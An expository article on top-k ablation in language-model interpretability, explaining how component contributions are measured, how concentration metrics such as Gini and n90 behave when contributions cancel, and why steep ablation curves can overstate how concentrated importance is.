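# What top-k ablation shows about how causal importance is spread across a language model's components

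## Ablation, top-k curves and the argument drawn from them

In top-k ablation, researchers rank a trained neural network's internal parts by how much each seems to matter for some behaviour, switch off the k highest-ranked parts together, and measure how much the output changes. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a trained network performs by looking inside it.

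Switching off a few components of a language model often changes its behaviour a lot. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, switched off five of the 784 attention heads in Qwen-2.5-7B. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems, fell by about 60 percentage points, while its average on four general benchmarks fell by about one point. A drop like this does not by itself show that a few parts of the model are responsible for the behaviour, or that those parts form one mechanism, though many researchers draw both conclusions.

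### How a transformer adds up its answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. The MLP block works on one position at a time. It contains thousands of neurons, and each responds more or less strongly to the incoming vector.

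None of these parts overwrites the vector. Each one adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, L, the total at a given position is

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_h a_{l,h} + m_l\Big)$$

where x₀ is the token's starting vector, a with subscripts l and h is the output of head h in layer l, and m is the output of that layer's MLP block. The MLP term breaks down further. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) set out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, it is a sum over neurons, with each neuron adding a fixed vector multiplied by the strength of its response. An experimenter can therefore cut the sum coarsely or finely. A component is any part that can be switched off separately: an attention head, an MLP block, one MLP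 neuron, or one channel of a head (a single number in the head's output before the model mixes the heads together).

To make a prediction, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one column for every token in its vocabulary. The result is one number per token, the token's logit. A function called softmax converts logits into probabilities, and the log-probability of token t is

$$\log p(t) = z_t - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

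with z for the logits. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, so only differences between logits matter. The most useful difference here is the margin, the answer's logit minus that of its strongest rival. Suppose that after "The Colosseum is in" the logit of "Rome" is 14 and the runner-up, "Paris", has 11. The margin is 3, and "Rome" is about 20 times as probable as "Paris" (e³ ≈ 20). The prediction flips when the margin reaches zero.

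Accuracy depends only on whether the margin is above or below zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. When measures disagree, they trust the difference between two logits most, because each component adds a roughly fixed amount to it.

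Since the final vector is a sum and the last multiplication is linear, the answer's logit is a sum as well, with one term for each component (and one for the starting vector). That term is the component's contribution:

$$\text{contribution}(c) = \frac{c \cdot w_{\text{answer}}}{\sigma}$$

Here c is the component's output and w is the matrix column for the answer. Before the last multiplication, the model divides the whole vector by σ, which depends on every component at once. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, held σ at its value in the intact run, which keeps the logit a plain sum. A component with a negative contribution lowers the answer's logit.

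### Switching components off

Contributions describe the unmodified model, whereas in ablation the experimenter replaces a component's output and runs the model again. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros as the replacement. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside the model. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another prompt, such as "The Louvre is in", and so removes only the information that differs between the two prompts. The choice of replacement can change the result, a problem discussed in the section on controls.

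The effect of an ablation is the change in the output. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define it in a way that covers one component or a whole set S:

$$\text{effect}(S) = \text{output with } S \text{ replaced} - \text{output of the intact model}$$

Nothing in this definition makes the effect of a set equal to the sum of its members' effects.

A component's effect can also differ from its contribution. The contribution counts only what the component adds directly to the answer's logit, but ablation also changes the input to every later component, which may change how those components behave. An early head can contribute almost nothing to the logit and still be essential because later heads use its output. McGrath and colleagues measured both quantities for every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on factual prompts and found that they differed in most layers.

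### Drawing the curve

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) applied the whole procedure to Google's gemma-4-12b to find out which attention heads make the model's answers to everyday reasoning puzzles resemble people's.

They first scored every head. For each puzzle they wrote variants that changed only incidental content ("the painting is North of Ali" became "the mountain is North of Ali") and variants that changed the relation the answer depends on ("North" became "South"). They copied one head's output from a variant into the run on the original puzzle and recorded how much the logit difference between the right and wrong answers changed. They averaged these changes over puzzles to give each head a content score and an abstraction score.

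Next they ranked the heads by content score minus abstraction score and set the outputs of the top k to zero simultaneously, at every token position. They repeated this for values of k from zero up to half the heads in the model. The top-k ablation curve plots a measure of the model's behavior against k. Most studies use accuracy, log-probability or a logit difference as the measure, but this one mainly used the correlation between the model's logit differences and human accuracy.

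For comparison, they also ablated k heads drawn at random from the remaining heads, repeating this five times for each k and averaging the results. Removing the content-sensitive heads damaged the match with human answers even at small k. Removing the heads at the top of the abstraction ranking did less damage than removing random ones.

Five random draws may be too few. An appendix to *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) shows how a small sample can mislead. Ablating one head selected by the paper's importance scores cut a model's GSM8K accuracy from 60.4% to 2.6%, while ablating three random early-layer heads, one at a time, made almost no difference on average. In a second model, with 7 billion parameters, ablating the selected head had a similar effect (68.8% to 1.4%), but ablating just one of the three random heads lowered accuracy by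 45 points. The paper draws no conclusion from the test and recommends sampling 10 to 20 random heads from each band of layers.

An experimenter can also keep the top k components and ablate the rest, which gives a keep-k curve. This curve may lead to different conclusions about which components matter than the curve from ablating the top k.

### What the ranking measures

The curve depends on the order in which researchers remove components, and they choose that order in different ways. Ranking components by contribution takes little compute, since one run of the model gives every component's score, but it misses the effects a component has through later ones.

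Ranking components by single ablation captures those indirect routes, but it needs a separate run for each component, which soon becomes impractical. For a 70-billion-parameter model processing a 1,024-token prompt, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons, treating each neuron at each token position as a separate component. Even when the runs are feasible, single ablation tests each component with all the others in place, whereas a top-k curve removes the top-ranked components together.

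A gradient estimate approximates single ablation at a fraction of the cost. The gradient gives the slope of the output with respect to a component's activation, and the estimate multiplies that slope by the size of the proposed change:

$$\widehat{\text{effect}}(c) = (c_{\text{replacement}} - c_{\text{intact}}) \cdot \frac{\partial\, \text{output}}{\partial c}$$

A gradient-based estimate can score every component on a pair of prompts with two forward runs and one backward run, but it approximates a curved function with a straight line. Kramár and colleagues identify two cases in which it misses components that matter. In the first, an attention pattern is saturated, meaning that a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, so the gradient is close to zero even though a full replacement would have a large effect. In the second, a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel,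 so a small error in one of them can make the estimate far too low. They recommend using the gradient as a filter, then running real ablations on the highest-scoring components.

Rankings also differ in how they treat sign. Kramár and colleagues rank components by absolute size, so a component that works strongly against the answer ranks near the top, even though removing it helps the model. A ranking by signed contribution puts the same component at the bottom.

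Bair and colleagues ablated each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B individually and ranked them by the effect. Removing the top five together lowered the GSM8K score by 47.9 points. When they instead chose the five one at a time, measuring all the remaining heads again after each removal, the score fell by 55.4 points. So the five heads that matter most individually were not the most damaging five to remove together. Their own method ablates random groups of heads and uses regression to estimate each head's share of the effect. Removing the five heads it ranked highest lowered the score by 48.4 points, and the ranking took 100 evaluations instead of 1,024.

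### Why concentration seemed likely

The expectation that a few components account for most of a model's performance goes back to pruning research. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, studied an English-to-French translation model and BERT, an early Google language model with 144 heads, which they had tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They first zeroed heads one at a time. In one part of the translation model, only 8 of the 96 heads made a statistically significant difference to translation quality when removed, and for half of those 8, removal improved it. The most harmful single removal lowered the model's BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, by about half a point from 36.05. They also reduced individual layers to one head each. This did little harm in most layers, but in one it lowered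 the score by more than 13.5 points.

"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" sorts the attention heads across a whole model by a gradient score and removes them in steps of 10%, least important first. Removing 20% of the translation model's heads or 40% of BERT's did no noticeable harm. On some other tasks, 50% or 60% of BERT's heads could be removed. Performance fell sharply beyond those points.

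These results suggested that importance is concentrated in a few heads, since most heads make no difference when removed. Evidence from the training of a smaller translation model also suggested this. In the first epochs (passes through the training data), quality fell in proportion to the share of heads pruned, as if all of them mattered about equally. From the tenth epoch on, up to 40% of heads could be pruned while the model kept 85–90% of its score. Elena Voita and colleagues put the idea in the title of a paper published in the same year: "Specialized heads do the heavy lifting, the rest can be pruned".

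The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) goes further, crediting Michel and colleagues with showing that 70–90% of BERT's heads can be removed with little loss of performance, and stating that "a few heads are critical while most are dispensable". Michel and colleagues' 2019 figures are lower, and they warn that "the majority of heads must remain" to avoid a catastrophic drop. Removing 40% of BERT's heads leaves about 86, far more than a few. They also removed the lowest-ranked heads first, the opposite order to top-k ablation, so their curve shows how many low-ranked heads a model can lose but not how much it depends on the highest-ranked ones. A head whose removal changes nothing may be idle, or another head may be able to do the same job.

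### The argument in four premises

Papers seldom spell out the reasoning that leads from a steep top-k curve to a single mechanism. It needs four premises.

1. *The ranking tracks causal importance.* Components near the top must matter in the intact model, and components near the bottom must not. This fails if other components take over when one is missing, because a component in constant use then looks unimportant. The section "When effects do not add: redundancy and compensation" tests it.

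2. *The drop exceeds what removing other components would cause.* Deleting any five heads does some harm, and a few heads are so basic that deleting them ruins nearly everything. "Controls: what the drop must exceed" deals with the comparison sets, and "Whether the drop is specific to the behaviour" with damage to other abilities.

3. *A steep drop means that importance is concentrated in the leading components,* the few with the largest contributions or effects. "What it means for importance to be concentrated" supplies the definition that this premise needs. "Why removing the top-ranked components first gives a steep curve" looks for other causes of steepness, and the sections on keeping components and on the models measured so far bring in the evidence.

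4. *A concentrated set is a single mechanism.* A mechanism is an organised set of components whose separate steps, and the way they combine, explain a behaviour across its inputs. A list of damaging heads says nothing yet about steps or organisation. "From a set of important components to a single mechanism" asks what would.

Papers often introduce the fourth premise through their wording. Studdiford and Lupyan refer to the model's "internal mechanisms (sets of attention heads)", which makes every set a mechanism by definition. Bair and colleagues found that two of the five heads they identified with GSM8K also appeared when they used plain arithmetic problems, and inferred that both datasets use the same underlying mathematical mechanisms. Yet they report that a model stripped of most heads other than the task-specific ones performed poorly, and by their account the task-specific heads are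 necessary but not sufficient for the task and do not form a self-contained circuit.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ranks five kinds of claim about a component from weakest to strongest: correlation with the behaviour, decodability (an outside observer could extract the relevant information from the component), an intervention effect, a specific causal contribution and a mechanistic role. Huang found five heads in the small model GPT-2 whose ablation hurt performance on a word-copying task more than ablating any of 1,000 random sets of five heads did, and claimed only an intervention effect for them.

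## What it means for importance to be concentrated

Importance is concentrated when a small fraction of a model's components accounts for a large fraction of the total. Economists measure the concentration of income the same way, and their methods also work for components if every contribution is positive. But many contributions to a logit are negative and partly cancel the positive ones, so it is unclear what the total should be. In one small model, reaching 90% of the total takes either 53 or 23,971 components, depending on the choice of total.

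### Measuring concentration

Suppose for now that every contribution is positive. Sort the n components from largest to smallest, and write c₍₁₎ for the largest contribution, c₍₂₎ for the next, and so on. The cumulative share of the top k is

$$S(k) = \frac{c_{(1)} + c_{(2)} + \dots + c_{(k)}}{c_{(1)} + c_{(2)} + \dots + c_{(n)}}$$

If six components contribute 5, 2, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 to a logit, the total is 10. The top component contributes 50% of the total, the top two contribute 70% and the top four contribute 90%. n90 is the smallest k at which S(k), the top k components' share of the total, reaches 0.9, so here n90 is 4.

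The Lorenz curve, which Max Lorenz introduced in 1905 to describe wealth, starts from the other end of the list. It plots the share held by the smallest x% of components against x. Equal contributions give a straight diagonal line, and unequal ones give a curve that sags below it. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve. It also equals the average difference between two components divided by twice the mean contribution:

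$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |c_i - c_j|}{2n \sum_i c_i}$$

G is 0 when all components contribute equally and approaches 1 when a single component contributes everything. G is 0.45 for the six components above.

Researchers already use these measures to study language models. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a small model write out solutions to maths problems. At each token, they measured how far its predictions differed from those of a stronger reasoning model. A few tokens accounted for most of the disagreement, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.936 over six benchmarks. They measured disagreement with cross-entropy, which is never negative, so the Lorenz curve works as intended.

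### Three reference distributions

Whether a share is large depends on what it is compared with. If all components contribute equally, the top 1% have 1% of the total importance.

Now suppose the contributions follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. A fraction e⁻ᵗ of them is larger than t, so the top fraction p consists of everything above t = −ln p. Its share of the total is

$$\int_{-\ln p}^{\infty} x e^{-x}\, dx = p(1 - \ln p)$$

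For the top 1% this comes to about 5.6%.

The Pareto distribution is far more unequal. The fraction of values larger than x falls in proportion to x⁻ᵅ, and the top fraction p has a share of

$$p^{\,1 - 1/\alpha}$$

An exponent α of 1.16 gives the "80:20 rule", in which the top 20% have 80% of the total. The top 1% then have about 53%.

| Distribution of contributions | Share held by the top 1% | Gini coefficient | n90, as a share of all components |
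|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1% | 0 | 90% |
| Exponential | 5.6% | 0.50 | 59% |
| Pareto, exponent 1.16 | 53% | 0.76 | 47% |

(These values are for a very long list. In a short list drawn from the Pareto distribution, the top share varies a lot from one draw to the next.)

The columns can give quite different impressions of how concentrated importance is. Between the exponential and the Pareto list, the share of the top 1% rises almost tenfold, while n90 falls only from 59% to 47% of the components. In the Pareto list, the top 1% of components have more than half the total importance, but reaching 90% takes another 46% of the components. A large n90 therefore doesn't rule out a few dominant components, because many small ones can add up to a substantial share of the total.

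### Heavy tails and long tails

The Pareto distribution has both a heavy tail and a long tail, which are at opposite ends of a ranked list of components. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when very large values are much more common than in an exponential distribution. These few largest values are at the far right of a histogram, but at the far left of a rank plot, which shows each contribution against its rank. The long tail is on the right of the rank plot and consists of the many components with small contributions.

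Shen and colleagues describe the disagreement between their two models as "sparse and heavy-tailed", meaning that a few tokens account for most of it. But a reader who pictures a rank plot could take "heavy-tailed" to mean that the many small values make up most of the total.

A long tail of components with small effects can add up to a large effect or cancel out. If 40,000 components each add 0.0001 to a logit, together they add 4, more than a leading component that adds 2. If half of them subtract 0.0001 instead, their total effect is zero.

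Exponents cause a similar problem, because the same data have a different exponent on each kind of plot. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* illustrates this with a million random numbers whose histogram follows a power law with exponent 2.5. A plot of how many numbers exceed each value has an exponent of 1.5. Swapping the axes, to show size against rank, gives an exponent of about 0.67.

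### Why a straight line is weak evidence

*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) warns against inferring a power law from a straight line on a log-log plot, as people often do, because a straight line is necessary but not sufficient. Any smooth curve looks straight over a small enough range, and *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* points out that for some other distributions this range can cover several orders of magnitude.

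Its example is a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 3. On logarithmic axes the slope of its density is

$$-1 - \frac{\ln x}{\sigma^2}$$

With σ = 3, the slope changes by only about 0.26 each time x grows tenfold. Random scatter in the data can easily hide a bend this small. A high R² (the fraction of the variance that a fitted line accounts for) doesn't show that the points follow a straight line, because slightly curved points also give a high R².

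*Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) suggests also plotting the data with only the vertical axis logarithmic, which can rule out some mistakes. An exponential distribution forms a straight line on this plot. If the data bend upwards there and downwards on the log-log plot, their tail is fatter than an exponential's but thinner than a power law's. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* tests how well a power law fits compared with log-normal, exponential and other alternatives.

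Whether the contributions follow a power law or a log-normal distribution may not matter much for measuring concentration. The log-normal distribution above has a thinner tail than any power law, but its top 1% have about 75% of the total, more than in the Pareto example. And a researcher who has computed every component's contribution can calculate the top share directly from them, without fitting a curve.

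### When contributions cancel

The measures above stop working for contributions to a logit because these can be negative. Suppose one component contributes +2 and another +1, while 1,000 components contribute +0.02 each and 1,000 more contribute −0.02 each. The net total is 3. The cumulative share down the sorted list rises to 767% before the negative contributions bring it back to 100%. The Gini coefficient, which should not exceed 1, is about 7.7.

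One can still ask how many components it takes to reach 90% of the total, but there are at least three totals to choose from. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, writes them as three conditions that the top k components have to meet:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{net total:} \quad & \sum_{i \le k} c_{(i)} \ge 0.9 \sum_i c_i \\
\text{positive total:} \quad & \sum_{i \le k} c_{(i)} \ge 0.9 \sum_i \max(c_i, 0) \\
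\text{absolute total:} \quad & \sum_{i \le k} |c|_{(i)} \ge 0.9 \sum_i |c_i|
\end{aligned}$$

For the absolute total, the ranking is also by absolute value. In the example, n90 is 2 for the net total, 887 for the positive total and 1,787 for the absolute total.

Oskin applied all three to a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, trained from scratch for the study. Each MLP neuron and each channel of an attention head counts as one component, for a total of 46,080. Contributions are measured relative to the average token, so a component that raises every logit equally contributes zero. Each of the 115 predictions tested was the model's first choice, with a probability of at least 0.3.

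| Total | Median n90 | Share of all components |
|---|---|---|
| Net | 53 | 0.1% |
| Positive contributions only | 11,974 | 26% |
| Absolute values | 23,971 | 52% |

The counts differ so much because most of the contributions cancel. The negative contributions added up to a median of 20 times the net total in this model, and a median of seven times across the eighteen models in the paper.

### Cancellation or concentration?

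A count of 53 out of 46,080 does not by itself show extreme concentration, because cancellation between positive and negative contributions can produce a small count even when no component stands out. Suppose 10,000 components make contributions of equal size, with 5,100 contributing +1 each and 4,900 contributing −1 each. The net total is 200, so any 180 of the positive components, less than 2% of all the components, are enough to reach 90% of it.

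Oskin's medians allow a rough estimate of how much cancellation and unequal component sizes each reduce the count. If the negative contributions add up to 20 times the net total, the positive ones must add up to 21 times, and the absolute total is 41 times the net. If all 46,080 components were the same size, it would take about 1,000 of them to reach 90% of the net. It takes 53, so these components are about 19 times the average size. Cancellation therefore reduces the count by a factor of about 41, and the unequal sizes reduce it by a further factor of about 19.

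The 53 components have about 2% of the absolute total. The same fraction from the top of an exponential list would have about 0.9%, and from the top of the Pareto list about 39%. Some negative contributions probably also rank near the top by size, so the share of the largest 53 of either sign is somewhat higher. By size alone, the contributions in this model are much closer to the exponential case than to the Pareto case.

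The net total is still the one to use for predicting the result of a top-k ablation. If effects added up, removing the 53 components would take away 90% of the net push towards the answer, however much the other 46,000 push in both directions. But when Oskin removed leading components, the logit fell by only about half the predicted amount, for reasons discussed in "When effects do not add: redundancy and compensation".

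### The case for the net total

Oskin's main argument is that the net total is what the model adds to the answer's logit, whereas the absolute total counts everything that pushes against the answer as part of the explanation for it.

The positive total has a different weakness: it barely distinguishes the answer from its rivals. For each of six models, Oskin collected 100 pairs of positions in ordinary text where the last four tokens were the same but the model confidently predicted different next tokens. At each position, the token that lost had 94–99% as much positive contribution as the token that won. Its net total was 63–84% of the winner's, while a random token's net total was about zero. The net total therefore separates plausible answers from implausible ones much better than the positive total does.

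The net total can also include push that doesn't distinguish the answer from its rivals. If a losing token gets 63–84% of the winner's net push, most of what the 53 components contribute to the answer would also favour that token. The net total measures the answer's logit against an average token, whereas the margin measures it against the strongest rival. Counting contributions to the margin would also be reasonable and could give a different list.

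Oskin also reports that the 90% threshold matters little. Across five of the models trained for the paper, the median count was 0.75 to 0.82 times as large at 80%, and 1.16 to 1.25 times as large at 99%. Oskin attributes this to the tail adding up to almost nothing. But this stability doesn't mean that the list has a natural end around rank 53. Going from 90% to 99% of the net takes roughly ten more components, each contributing about 1% of it. The components after those are still positive, and together they take the running sum to about 21 times the net before the negative contributions bring it down again. Crediting the first 53 components is a convention, because the arithmetic doesn't require the negative contributions to cancel the later positive ones rather than the first 53.

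### When the net total fails

Dividing by a net total becomes unreliable when the net is close to zero. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, trace a prediction backwards through the model, dividing the credit at each step in proportion to signed contributions. If the contributions at a step nearly cancel, the shares become enormous, and repeated steps make the problem worse. They therefore stop the denominator from getting too small:

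$$\text{denominator} = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i r_i\Big) \cdot \max\Big(\Big|\sum_i r_i\Big|,\ \beta \sum_i |r_i|\Big)$$

Here r stands for the signed contributions at that step, and β is normally 0.8. A test on 15 short prompts checked whether blanking out the highest-ranked input tokens first did more damage than blanking out the lowest-ranked first. Without a minimum (β = 0), the ranking passed on 53% of prompts, where chance is 50%. With β at 0.2 or above, it passed on all of them.

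Oskin discusses this result and replies that n90 involves a single sum and no repeated division, which fairly answers the problem of growing errors. But the net total in Oskin's model is only about a fortieth of the absolute total, and the rule that Chen and colleagues use would replace it with a denominator about 33 times as large.

A single sum can also be misleading. Oskin trained the same model several times from different random starting points. In one of the five successful runs, four attention channels in an early layer added nearly the same large vector at every position. In that run, the net count fell to one or two components, and the net total was negative for 39% of the pairs described above. Subtracting each component's average output brought the count back to 94 and reduced the negative cases to 3%. A very small n90 can therefore come from a constant unrelated to the particular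 prediction.

Chen and colleagues found a related pattern in GPT-2 small. They gave the model unfinished texts about two people, in which it has to supply the name that has occurred only once. For example, if Alice and Bob visit a shop and Bob then hands a drink to somebody, the answer is Alice. They compared these with similar texts in which no name repeats. Components that earlier experiments had linked to the task were credited with much less importance in the comparison texts. Heads in the first layer remained important, which suggests that they make a large, roughly constant contribution to every prediction, whether or not the task is present.

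Another solution is to make every share positive. *TPA* (2025), a method for detecting made-up answers, notes that direct attribution is unstable when the heads' contributions sum to zero, and instead divides the credit in proportion to the exponential of each contribution. This always gives usable shares, but they are no longer proportional to the contributions themselves. If three heads contribute +1, 0 and −1, the head that contributes nothing gets about 24% of the credit, and the head that opposes the answer gets about 9%.

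Contributions can also cancel between prompts. A component that adds 2 on half the prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half has an average contribution of zero, although it matters on every prompt. For this reason, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which adds up the influence of one part of a model on another over a whole dataset, keeps a second version based on absolute values. An absolute total is useful for finding strong influences, but it is a poor measure of how many components account for one answer.

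### Whether the cancelling components are idle

Oskin rejects the conclusion that the thousands of components outside the net count do nothing, and several of the paper's experiments are relevant to this question.

Some of the cancelling components might be suppressing the answer's rivals. To test this, Oskin measured the negative contributions to the losing token in each pair. In the main model, they added up to 0.96 times the token's positive contributions, compared with 0.97 for another plausible token and 1.02 for a random one. Removing the eight components that most opposed the losing token raised its logit by 0.3, compared with 0.0 when Oskin did the same for the other plausible token. In the original GPT-2, the increases were 1.6 and 1.8. So the opposing components do affect the output, but Oskin found no sign that they act specifically on the losing token.

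That result comes from thousands of small contributions on ordinary text, and it doesn't rule out a few specialised components. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) acknowledges that its method, which also explains logits, misses "suppressive mechanisms such as the negative name mover heads", which push against the correct name in the task with Alice and Bob. Treating every negative contribution as background would hide these heads.

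The components outside the net count might instead be preparing information for later tokens. To test this, Oskin removed everything at one position except the components in the net count. The average prediction error (cross-entropy) over the next sixteen tokens rose by 0.090, compared with 0.071 when a random set of the same size was kept instead. Both increases are small, so later predictions didn't depend much on what the missing components had written at that position. We can learn little from how similar the two increases are, since nearly everything is missing in both cases.

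Oskin's preferred explanation is that most of the work is moving information from layer to layer and keeping it organised. For each layer, Oskin fitted a fixed linear map that predicts the layer's output from its input, whatever the text. This map accounted for 74% of what a typical layer adds, measured by vector length, or about 55% by squared length, the more common measure. When the map replaced a single layer at the position of the prediction, the model still chose the same token in a median of 92% of cases. This supports the idea that much of a layer's work is routine. It doesn't show that the cancelling contributions and the routine work are the same thing, and routine work may still be necessary.

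Some components outside the count are necessary because they provide input to the leading ones. Removing a neuron's eight strongest sources in earlier layers reduced its activation to about a third of normal, while removing eight random earlier components left it unchanged. Contributions measure only direct effects, so the net count of 53 is the number of contributions needed to match 90% of the net push, not the number of components the prediction depends on.

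### Confident predictions rest on fewer components

The count also depends on which predictions a researcher includes. Oskin found that the more confident the model was in its answer, the fewer components it took to reach 90% of the net total. The median of 53 is for predictions with a probability of at least 0.3, so including less certain ones would raise it.

This makes published counts hard to compare. A study that uses only easy, predictable prompts will tend to report fewer components than one that uses typical text, even on the same model. The count also depends on the unit. Treating each attention head as one component, instead of counting its channels separately, lowers Oskin's median from 53 to 24. When Oskin compared models that differed mainly in their activation function (the rule that sets how strongly a neuron responds to its input), their order stayed the same at every level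 of confidence. Differences between models can therefore be meaningful when the confidence threshold, the unit and the choice of total are the same.

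## Why removing the top-ranked components first gives a steep curve

When researchers ablate components in order of contribution, largest first, the output falls fastest at the start. This happens whenever some components contribute more than others, even if the leading ones supply less than half of the answer's logit. To see why, suppose that contributions add, meaning that ablating a component removes exactly its contribution and changes nothing else. This assumption fails in real models, as "When effects do not add: redundancy and compensation" explains, but even in this simple case a steep curve is easy to overinterpret.

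### The shape of an additive curve

Write c₍ᵢ₎ for the i-th largest contribution. Ablating the top k components lowers the answer's logit by

$$D(k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_{(i)}$$

and the k-th removal costs

$$D(k) - D(k-1) = c_{(k)} \le c_{(k-1)}$$

Because the ranking puts the largest contributions first, no removal lowers the logit by more than the one before it. If all contributions are equal, the logit falls in a straight line. Otherwise it falls steeply at first and then flattens. This happens even when contributions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, where no component stands out and the top 1% supply just under 2% of the total.

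Random removal gives a straight line on average, since each removal costs the mean contribution. The top-k curve therefore lies below the random one for every unequal list. Doing more damage than random removal shows that contributions differ and that the ranking has found some of the larger ones. (Ranking and testing on the same prompts can widen the gap further, a problem for the section on controls.)

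Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, prove the equivalent results for a test that replaces a model's inputs, such as the pixels of an image, one at a time. If the model is additive, the signed area between the resulting curve and a straight line joining its ends is

$$A = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Big(\frac{n+1}{2} - j\Big)\,\Delta_j$$

where Δⱼ is the change caused by the j-th replacement. Sorting the changes from largest to smallest gives the largest possible area, and a random order gives zero on average.

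The same formula applies to components. When all contributions are positive, dividing A by n times the total gives half the Gini coefficient, so a complete top-k curve, continued until no components are left, contains the same information about concentration as the Lorenz curve. Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, also use a Gini-style score to summarise a whole curve, which plots a network's accuracy as they distort its training images more and more. They argue that two networks can end at the same accuracy after losing it at different rates, which a comparison of final accuracy would miss. Top-k studies usually plot only the start of the curve and leave out the end.

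A skewed list of scores and a steep curve are also not independent signs of concentration, because if effects add, the skew alone would produce the steep drop. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) reports that in all six models it examines, a few heads have large positive scores and most are close to zero, and that ablating the top-scoring heads sharply reduces how well the models retrieve information from the prompt. The ablation does show that the scores track something the models use, especially since ablating up to 50 of the lowest-ranked heads harmed neither retrieval nor answers from memory.

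### Twenty large contributions and 6,000 small ones

Suppose 20 components each contribute 0.2 to an answer's logit and 6,000 others each contribute 0.001, for a total of 10. The next-highest answer has a logit of 7, which ablation doesn't change, so the margin is 3.

Each of the first 20 removals lowers the answer's logit by 0.2. After 15 removals the two tokens tie at 7, and the 16th flips the prediction. Removing all 20, which are 0.33% of the components, lowers the logit to 6. Removing 20 random components lowers it by about 0.03 on average. About 94% of random sets contain none of the large components, and removing one of these sets lowers the logit by exactly 0.02.

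The top 20 components supply 40% of the original logit, and the tail supplies the other 60%. On a plot, the result still looks like strong evidence that 20 components produce the answer, because removing them does about 120 times as much damage as removing the average random set, and the prediction flips after 16 removals out of a possible 6,020. Removing the top 20 leaves a logit of 6, all of it from the tail. Removing only the tail leaves 4, which also flips the prediction, so both groups are necessary sets and neither can beat the rival without the other. It takes 5,020 components, or 83% of them, to reach 90% of the total.

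The start of the curve doesn't show this. A second model could have 50 components that contribute 0.2 each and 5,970 that contribute nothing. The answer's logit would again be 10, the first 20 removals would give the same curve, and the prediction would flip at the same point. A researcher who stops at k = 20 therefore cannot tell the two models apart, even though in the second model 45 components reach 90% of the total.

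The flip point also depends on the rival's logit. If that logit were 5 instead of 7 in the first model, the answer would still be ahead by 1 after the researcher removed all 20 leading components. Removing another 1,000 would produce a tie, so the prediction would flip at the 1,021st removal instead of the 16th, even though the components behind the answer are the same.

### How the output measure creates or hides a cliff

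The table shows results for the first model as its components are ablated. The probabilities are calculated as if the answer and its rival were the only two candidates, and the perplexity of a single token is 1 divided by its probability.

| Components removed | Answer's logit | Margin | First choice | Probability | Log-probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | answer | 95% | −0.05 | 1.05 |
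| 5 | 9 | 2 | answer | 88% | −0.13 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 8 | 1 | answer | 73% | −0.31 | 1.37 |
| 15 | 7 | 0 | tie | 50% | −0.69 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 6.8 | −0.2 | rival | 45% | −0.80 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 6 | −1 | rival | 27% | −1.31 | 3.7 |
| 6,020 | 0 | −7 | rival | 0.09% | −7.00 | 1,098 |

The 20 leading components all contribute the same amount, so which of them comes 16th is arbitrary. But the answer changes from right to wrong at the 16th removal, which makes that component look decisive. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a threshold can make one contributor among many look like the only one that matters, and can also make large contributors look irrelevant. In their example, GPT-2 medium completes "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". As they patch successive layers, the answer's rank jumps around layer 15 and its probability around layer 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly.

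Scoring whole answers makes the threshold stricter. If a model must get 20 tokens in a row right, and its accuracy on each token falls from 99% to 95%, the share of fully correct answers falls from about 82% to 36% (assuming independent errors).

Log-probability changes smoothly, but not in proportion to the contributions. The first removal lowers it by 0.010 and the 20th by 0.142, about 14 times as much, although both components contribute equally to the logit. Across these 20 removals, the log-probability curve gets steeper while the logit falls in a straight line. Hama and colleagues show that sorting by contribution still gives the most extreme curve for any increasing function of a sum, which includes the probability in this example, so the ranking remains the right one.

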